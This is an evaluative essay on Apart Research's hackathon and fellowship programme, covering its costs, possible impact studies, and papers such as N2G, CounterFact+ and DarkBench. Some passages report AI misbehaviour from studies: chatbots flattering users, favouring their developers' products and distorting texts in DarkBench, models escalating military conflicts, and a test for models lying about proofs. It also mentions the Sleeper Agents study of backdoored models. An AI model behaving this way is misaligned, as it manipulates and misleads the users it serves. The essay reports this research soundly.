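The reviewer also wondered whether funding individuals directly would be more efficient. Apart replied that individuals would lack structure and guidance, and that its sprints find talented people whom other funders would overlook. In an earlier appeal, Apart put the direct cost of a fellow at about $3,000, and its more recent figure is $5,000. If a funder paid $5,000 directly to a fellow, it would come to between $21 and $42 an hour for the minimum hours of a fellowship. That could support a student in Hanoi but would make little difference to an engineer in London, and neither would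 get a research manager or deadlines. A funder could also combine the two approaches. In early 2024, Apart wanted to pay each fellow $1,000 for reaching agreed milestones.

Finding the fellows costs about as much as supporting them. If all 45 sprints had cost the $12,500 that Apart now quotes, it would have spent about $5,400 on sprints per fellow. A funder who already knows a promising researcher can avoid this expense, so Apart's case depends on finding people nobody else would. In the LinkedIn data, 46 of the 52 Apart fellows had not done another fellowship first, but the proportion was almost the same across all nine programmes, so this is only weak evidence that Apart finds people others would miss.

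An invented example shows how far selection could exaggerate the fellowship's effect. Suppose that 25% of the people Apart selects would have found a job in AI safety within two years anyway, compared with 5% of those it turns away. If 29% of fellows then find one, comparing them with the people Apart rejected would make the fellowship appear to have raised their chances by 24 percentage points, when it had raised them by only four.

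Testimonials are more direct evidence, because fellows know what they were planning to do instead. Marks may have had a good idea of how long he would otherwise have taken, but nobody outside Apart seems to have checked his estimate, and Apart published it while asking for donations. People who got little from the fellowship are also less likely to write a testimonial, and gratitude can influence what the others write. One early fellow who was still looking for work credited Apart in advance, writing that any future job in AI safety would "be because of Apart Lab's help".

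Marks's fellowship would look like a bargain even if he had overestimated its benefit fivefold. Apart would still have saved him about four months, for perhaps $10,000 including the cost of finding him. But we can't tell from his estimate how many of the other 104 fellows gained as much.

### How Apart could find out

Apart could learn a lot by tracking the teams that narrowly miss selection. For example, the September 2026 sprint drew 234 reports, so if Apart invited the top 20% to Studio, 47 teams got in. The 20 teams just above the cutoff and the 20 just below it would have been about equally good, especially since one judge found that his standards drifted over just eight reports. If the teams above the cutoff were doing much better two years later, the invitation would be the most likely reason.

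Rejected teams have little reason to answer Apart's surveys, so public records would be a better source for everyone's jobs and papers. Someone outside Apart should decide what counts as a job in AI safety, ideally without knowing who was invited.

One sprint would probably not be enough, because with three people to a team it would provide only about 60 people on each side of the line. If an invitation doubled the share working in AI safety from 20% to 40%, the study would need about 80 people on each side, or two sprints, for a good chance of detecting the effect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 on each side, or five sprints. The smaller rise is more realistic because most Studio participants never reach the fellowship. Teammates also tend to have similar career outcomes, so the study would need even more people.

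A lottery would give a cleaner comparison, because Apart's staff don't choose by score alone and the teams just above the line may differ from those just below it in ways the scores don't reflect, such as reliability. Apart could accept the clearly strongest teams, decline the clearly weakest and draw lots among the rest. It was already turning away qualified applicants in late 2025. It could also give a few of the losing teams $5,000 in cash, which would begin to answer the reviewer's question about funding individuals.

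Both designs would measure the benefit to borderline teams, and someone as able as Marks might benefit more or less than they do. Neither design could measure the effect of the sprint itself, because everyone in the comparison would already have attended one. To measure that, Apart would need oversubscribed local sites to allocate places by lottery, and would then have to track the applicants who missed out.

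## Does research that begins at a hackathon last?

Some research that begins at a hackathon does last. Two projects from a single Apart sprint in November 2022 became papers that other researchers built on, and one of their methods was still in use in 2026. But the weekend produced only the first experiments. The papers came out five to eight months later, and Esben Kran, who then led Apart, co-wrote both.

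### Where the papers appeared

Apart Research still listed its output as 22 peer-reviewed papers "at top AI conferences" in an event listing from around January 2026. That description is generous, because the papers passed quite different levels of review.

Two papers appeared at main conferences: DarkBench, a set of tests for manipulative chatbots, at ICLR 2025, and Luke Marks's paper on learning from human feedback, at NeurIPS 2024. But *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) appeared in the Findings of ACL, the main conference on language processing. Findings is a companion volume for papers that reviewers consider sound but that don't make the main programme. Apart's research page listed the paper only as "ACL 2023". Apart Research likewise told funders that an early project by Alex Foote had become "a publication at ICLR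 2023", though elsewhere in the same proposal it placed its ICLR work in a workshop.

NeurIPS accepted five Apart papers in the second half of 2025, four of them for workshops. Apart mentioned another acceptance, for a sprint project whose team had joined the fellowship. It was waiting for decisions on two papers at ICLR and three at IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. The workshop share of the full 22 is harder to work out, because Apart's research page listed 13 papers up to November 2024 and gave a venue for only one.

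That list included at least one paper that did not come out of the programme, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a widely cited study led by Anthropic. Fazl Barez, Apart's former research director, was one of its dozens of authors. If Apart included *Sleeper Agents* when identifying which institutions cite its research, that paper could account for many of those institutions.

Apart has also given two different counts of its orals at ICLR 2025, talks the conference reserves for a small minority of papers. It claimed two in its mid-2025 campaign, but only one, for DarkBench, in November. Sami Jawhar, who co-wrote DarkBench, almost certainly presented one of the original two. The other may have been a talk at an ICLR workshop, or a mistake. Apart described orals as the top 1.8% of accepted papers, but 1.8% is probably their share of all submissions.

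### Two papers from one weekend

Apart ran its Interpretability Hackathon with Neel Nanda, a prominent interpretability researcher, from 11 to 13 November 2022. Apart's *The Interpretability Hackathon* lists 25 entries. One was by Foote, a data scientist who wanted to make it easier to tell what a model's neurons do.

A neuron in a language model is a small unit that responds strongly, or "fires", when the model reads certain text. Researchers often guess at a neuron's role by reading the passages that make it fire most strongly. This is slow, and a pattern that looks obvious in twenty passages may be wrong. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) automated the process in *N2G* with a tool called Neuron to Graph. The tool first cuts each passage down to a short stretch that still makes the neuron fire. Next, it hides words one at a time to see which matter, and swaps those for likely alternatives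 to get more examples. It then combines the results into a graph of word sequences. One graph describes a neuron that fires on "except" when any of a few particular words comes before it.

Each graph predicts when its neuron will fire, so Foote and his co-authors tested the predictions on new text for 50 random neurons in each of the six layers of a small model. In the first layer, the graphs predicted 85% of the neurons' firings, and 74% of their predictions were correct. In the last layer, those figures fell to 67% and 45%. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to abstract ideas, such as software licensing, which are hard to capture with a set of exact words. Foote and his co-authors expected this problem to be worse in larger models.

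According to *Results from the interpretability hackathon*, Foote's weekend report already contained methods for trimming and varying the passages. The graphs and the accuracy test seem to have come later, when he was working with Kran, Barez and others. A follow-up, *Neuron to Graph* (2023), produced graphs for every neuron in a small model in about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

OpenAI's researchers then used an improved version of N2G in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). A sparse autoencoder re-describes a model's activity as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. It helps researchers only if they can tell what the features mean, and the available explanations in ordinary English were often too broad. The team chose N2G because it needed much less computation, though it could express less. They used it to show that one autoencoder design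 produced features that were easier to describe. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) used N2G similarly, to compare three versions of a tool for studying how models reason.

This is stronger evidence than a citation, since both teams ran the method and drew conclusions from it. Such use would be easy to miss, because a project's stars on the code-sharing site GitHub don't show whether other teams have written their own versions. Apart Research's version of N2G had only 23 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again.

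The other project from that weekend was about editing, which means changing a fact that a model has memorised without retraining the whole model. A good edit changes only that fact. In one example, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. When they mentioned the Louvre before an unrelated sentence, the model's output also gave Rome as Obama's birthplace. They called such edits "loud facts".

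The standard test at the time, CounterFact, did not detect this because its questions about related facts did not mention the edit. The Apart team put a statement of the edit in front of each question and called the new test CounterFact+. The table gives their results for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. Each score is the share of questions on which the model still ranked the correct answer above the one the edit had introduced.

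| | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 83% | 63% | 20 points |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% | 25 points |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 42 points |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 46 points |

The unedited model also did worse on the new test, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read. So only about 26 points of the drop for ROME, and 22 for MEMIT, seem to come from the edit. Even so, both methods scored below simple fine-tuning on the new test, after matching or beating it on the old one. Fine-tuning was worse, though, at making an edit hold when someone reworded the question.

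To catch changes to words other than the old and new answers, the team also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the edit. This is the sum of P(w) × log(P(w)/P*(w)) over all possible next words, where P(w) is a word's probability before the edit and P*(w) is its probability afterwards. It is zero if the edit changes nothing. From the old test to the new one, the divergence rose about elevenfold for MEMIT and by about 60% for fine-tuning.

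Other researchers quickly took up the main finding. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023), a comparison of editing methods, made it the basis of "Distract Neighbourhood", one of three tests for side effects. One method, MEND, scored 73.5% on a test of whether other facts about the edited subject remained intact, but only 33.0% on Distract Neighbourhood. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024), a survey of what goes wrong in editing, adopted the same test.

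But the test did not become standard practice. Liu, Xu and colleagues found in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) that researchers still mostly relied on older tests that compare a model's answers with fixed correct ones. When Liu and colleagues made a safeguard against side effects 10,000 times weaker, scores on the older tests moved by less than three percentage points, while the share of questions on which the edited model's most likely next word matched the original model's fell from 95% to 74%.

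One of their replacement measures was the KL divergence between the model before and after the edit, which Apart's team had used three years earlier. They neither claimed to have invented it nor cited Apart's paper. KL divergence is a common tool, so they could easily have thought of using it independently. Apart's team had spotted a real problem early, and some researchers listened, but most of the field carried on as before.

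Neither paper shows what newcomers can do by themselves. Barez shared equal credit with Foote on the first, and four of the second paper's five authors listed Apart as an affiliation. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, its first author, was Apart's co-director by early 2024. The two papers are also the successes among 25 entries, so they are weak evidence of what happens to a typical sprint project.

### DarkBench and the critique of Meta's tests

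In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots for dark patterns, which are design tricks that get people to do things they did not intend. They looked for six kinds of behaviour, including favouring the developer's own products, posing as a friend, flattering users' existing opinions, and changing the meaning of a text when asked only to summarise or rephrase it. They wrote some of the 660 prompts by hand and generated the rest with language models. They gave the prompts to 14 models and used three of those same models to assess the 9,240 replies, with human experts checking samples.

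The judges found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Changing the meaning of a text was the most common pattern, at 79%, and flattery was the least common, at 13%.

The team wrote the prompts to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures do not mean that half of ordinary chatbot conversations involve manipulation. The comparison between models is more informative, though Gemini was more lenient than the other judges when it rated its own family for favouring Google's products. Kran and colleagues also went beyond their evidence when they wrote that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. They studied the replies, and a model could develop that tendency without anyone intending it.

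DarkBench began at Apart's sprints, according to its acknowledgements, but not everyone who worked on it was a newcomer. Kran was Apart's chief executive at the time, and Jawhar, one of five authors who contributed equally, had already joined METR. The Long-Term Future Fund helped pay for the work.

Apart Research said that several news outlets covered DarkBench and that the paper led the EU AI Office to invite Kran to help with tests for manipulation. Apart's new Research Division studies the same subject, so the paper may have strongly influenced Apart's own direction. DarkBench tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so its scores will matter less over time than whether people run its prompts on newer models.

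Apart's other main example of influence is *Rethinking CyberSecEval* (2024), a critique of the cybersecurity tests that Meta developed alongside its Llama models. By Apart's account, the team delivered it to Meta's staff at a conference, and the work helped Apart's staff get invited onto a panel at the EU AI Office's first workshop on evaluations. Apart did not say whether Meta changed its tests, so the critique is better evidence that companies and regulators will listen to Apart than that it improved how companies measure risk.

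### Results other than papers

A sprint can also produce something useful to the organisation that commissions it. Apart Research told donors that METR had outsourced to it the creation of "hundreds of Tasks" for testing AI models. If this refers to the March 2024 sprint, most of the tasks were never developed beyond ideas. The 28 that participants built would still be a good result for a weekend if METR could use them, but Apart's figures do not include how many METR kept.

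The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can work together, commissioned a sprint in 2023 to inform its report on the risks of interactions between many AI systems. More than 150 people signed up and 21 teams submitted reports. Apart Research said that two projects contributed to the foundation's report and that two led to papers at NeurIPS workshops. By that count, between two and four of the 21 projects contributed to later publications, depending on whether the two pairs overlap.

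One of the workshop papers was probably EscalAItion, which found that language models tended to escalate conflicts in military scenarios. Apart wrote in *Demonstrate and evaluate risks from AI to society*, its announcement of a later sprint, that the workshop accepted the paper "following more research". Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director, said the event ran smoothly despite tight deadlines and drew many more people than he expected. In the feedback Apart quoted, he didn't comment on the quality of the research.

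Apart also reported that it had helped one team win £60,000 in research grants from the UK AI Security Institute. Funders award grants based on plans rather than completed work, but this funder was an outside body with its own experts. Apart's broader statement that Anthropic, the institute and the EU AI Office have all "used" its work is harder to assess, because Apart doesn't say what they used or how.

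### Are these the right questions?

Published criticism of Apart's research is rare. The clearest example is Renan Araujo's doubt about its emphasis on publishing. Apart has been more critical of itself, and in early 2024 it listed its own lack of "research taste", meaning judgement about which questions are worth studying, as a way it might fail. It feared that it would steer people towards unimportant or even harmful topics. It also worried about publishing work that would make dangerous AI abilities easier to build.

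Its remedies for poor taste were advice from outsiders, experienced collaborators and peer review. Peer review is probably the weakest of these, because reviewers for machine learning conferences check whether a paper is new and sound, and a paper can be both without making AI safer.

In its 2025 campaign, Apart Research also said its hackathon model might face "diminishing returns on novelty". This seems likely if the topics stay the same, because newcomers with 48 hours will tend to choose the same obvious ideas. Apart's answer was to keep moving into neglected areas. It has since run sprints on physics and on writing provably secure software, which should at least delay the problem.

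A weekend also limits how much evidence a team can collect. At the secure software sprint in May 2026, one team tested whether an AI critic could help another model repair code that had failed a formal check. The team reported in its summary on Apart's research page that success within two attempts rose from 66% to 72%, a difference of three tasks out of 50. Nine tasks went faster with the critic and six went slower, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 60% of the time. A stronger critic then solved one more task, and the team concluded that the quality of the critic matters more than having one, which may be right but can't be established from one task.

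Another team at the same sprint dealt with the time limit better. They designed a test that uses proof-checking software to catch a model lying about whether its proof worked. Both models they tested reported their results honestly under deadline pressure. The team called this a feasibility pilot and released 121 tasks for others to use. Teams seem able to show in a weekend that an experiment is possible, but they often don't have time to find out the answer.

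Apart has rejected the idea that it "just does hackathons". In 2025, it said that most of its working hours went into the longer stages, and that between nine and fifteen of its researchers had presented at each of the three most recent major machine learning conferences. It also objected to the label "undergraduate talent pipeline", saying that most sprint participants were graduate students or more advanced, and that about 30–40% were mid-career technical professionals. The papers from 2022 fit its first point, since they needed months of work after the sprint. The second point matters less for research taste, because an experienced engineer will write better code than an undergraduate but may know just as little about which safety problems matter.

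There was a similar argument online about AI Safety Camp, another part-time programme for newcomers. A critic looked for papers from its projects since 2022 and found one in a second-tier journal and one at a NeurIPS workshop. Remmelt Ellen, one of its organisers, replied that the camp did not aim for prestigious venues, that measures of prestige are easy to game, and that most groundbreaking safety research had first appeared outside peer-reviewed journals. The critic accepted that prestige was a flawed measure but still saw peer review as a basic check that work is new, clear and good enough to take seriously.

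Apart sides with the critic here, since it treats a conference paper as the fellowship's main product. Its work therefore gets more outside checking than a blog post would. But fellows who need a paper for their CV within six months have a reason to choose questions that can yield an accepted paper in that time, and someone with more time might choose differently. N2G, CounterFact+, DarkBench and the CyberSecEval critique all measure models or check other people's measurements, and none is a method for making a model behave better. Such projects suit newcomers because they need few resources and have a clear end, and the field does need good tests.

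The critic of AI Safety Camp also compared the work behind two posts. One of the critic's own had taken nine weeks of full-time work, and the critic thought it not quite good enough to publish. A team at the camp had spent 12 to 15 person-weeks, by one member's estimate, on a post that the critic thought slightly weaker. The member replied that they were beginners, worked about ten hours a week and spent much of that time learning. Apart's fellows are in much the same position. Three fellows working the minimum ten hours a week for 12 to 24 weeks do the equivalent of 9 to 18 full-time weeks in total, which is not much for a first paper.
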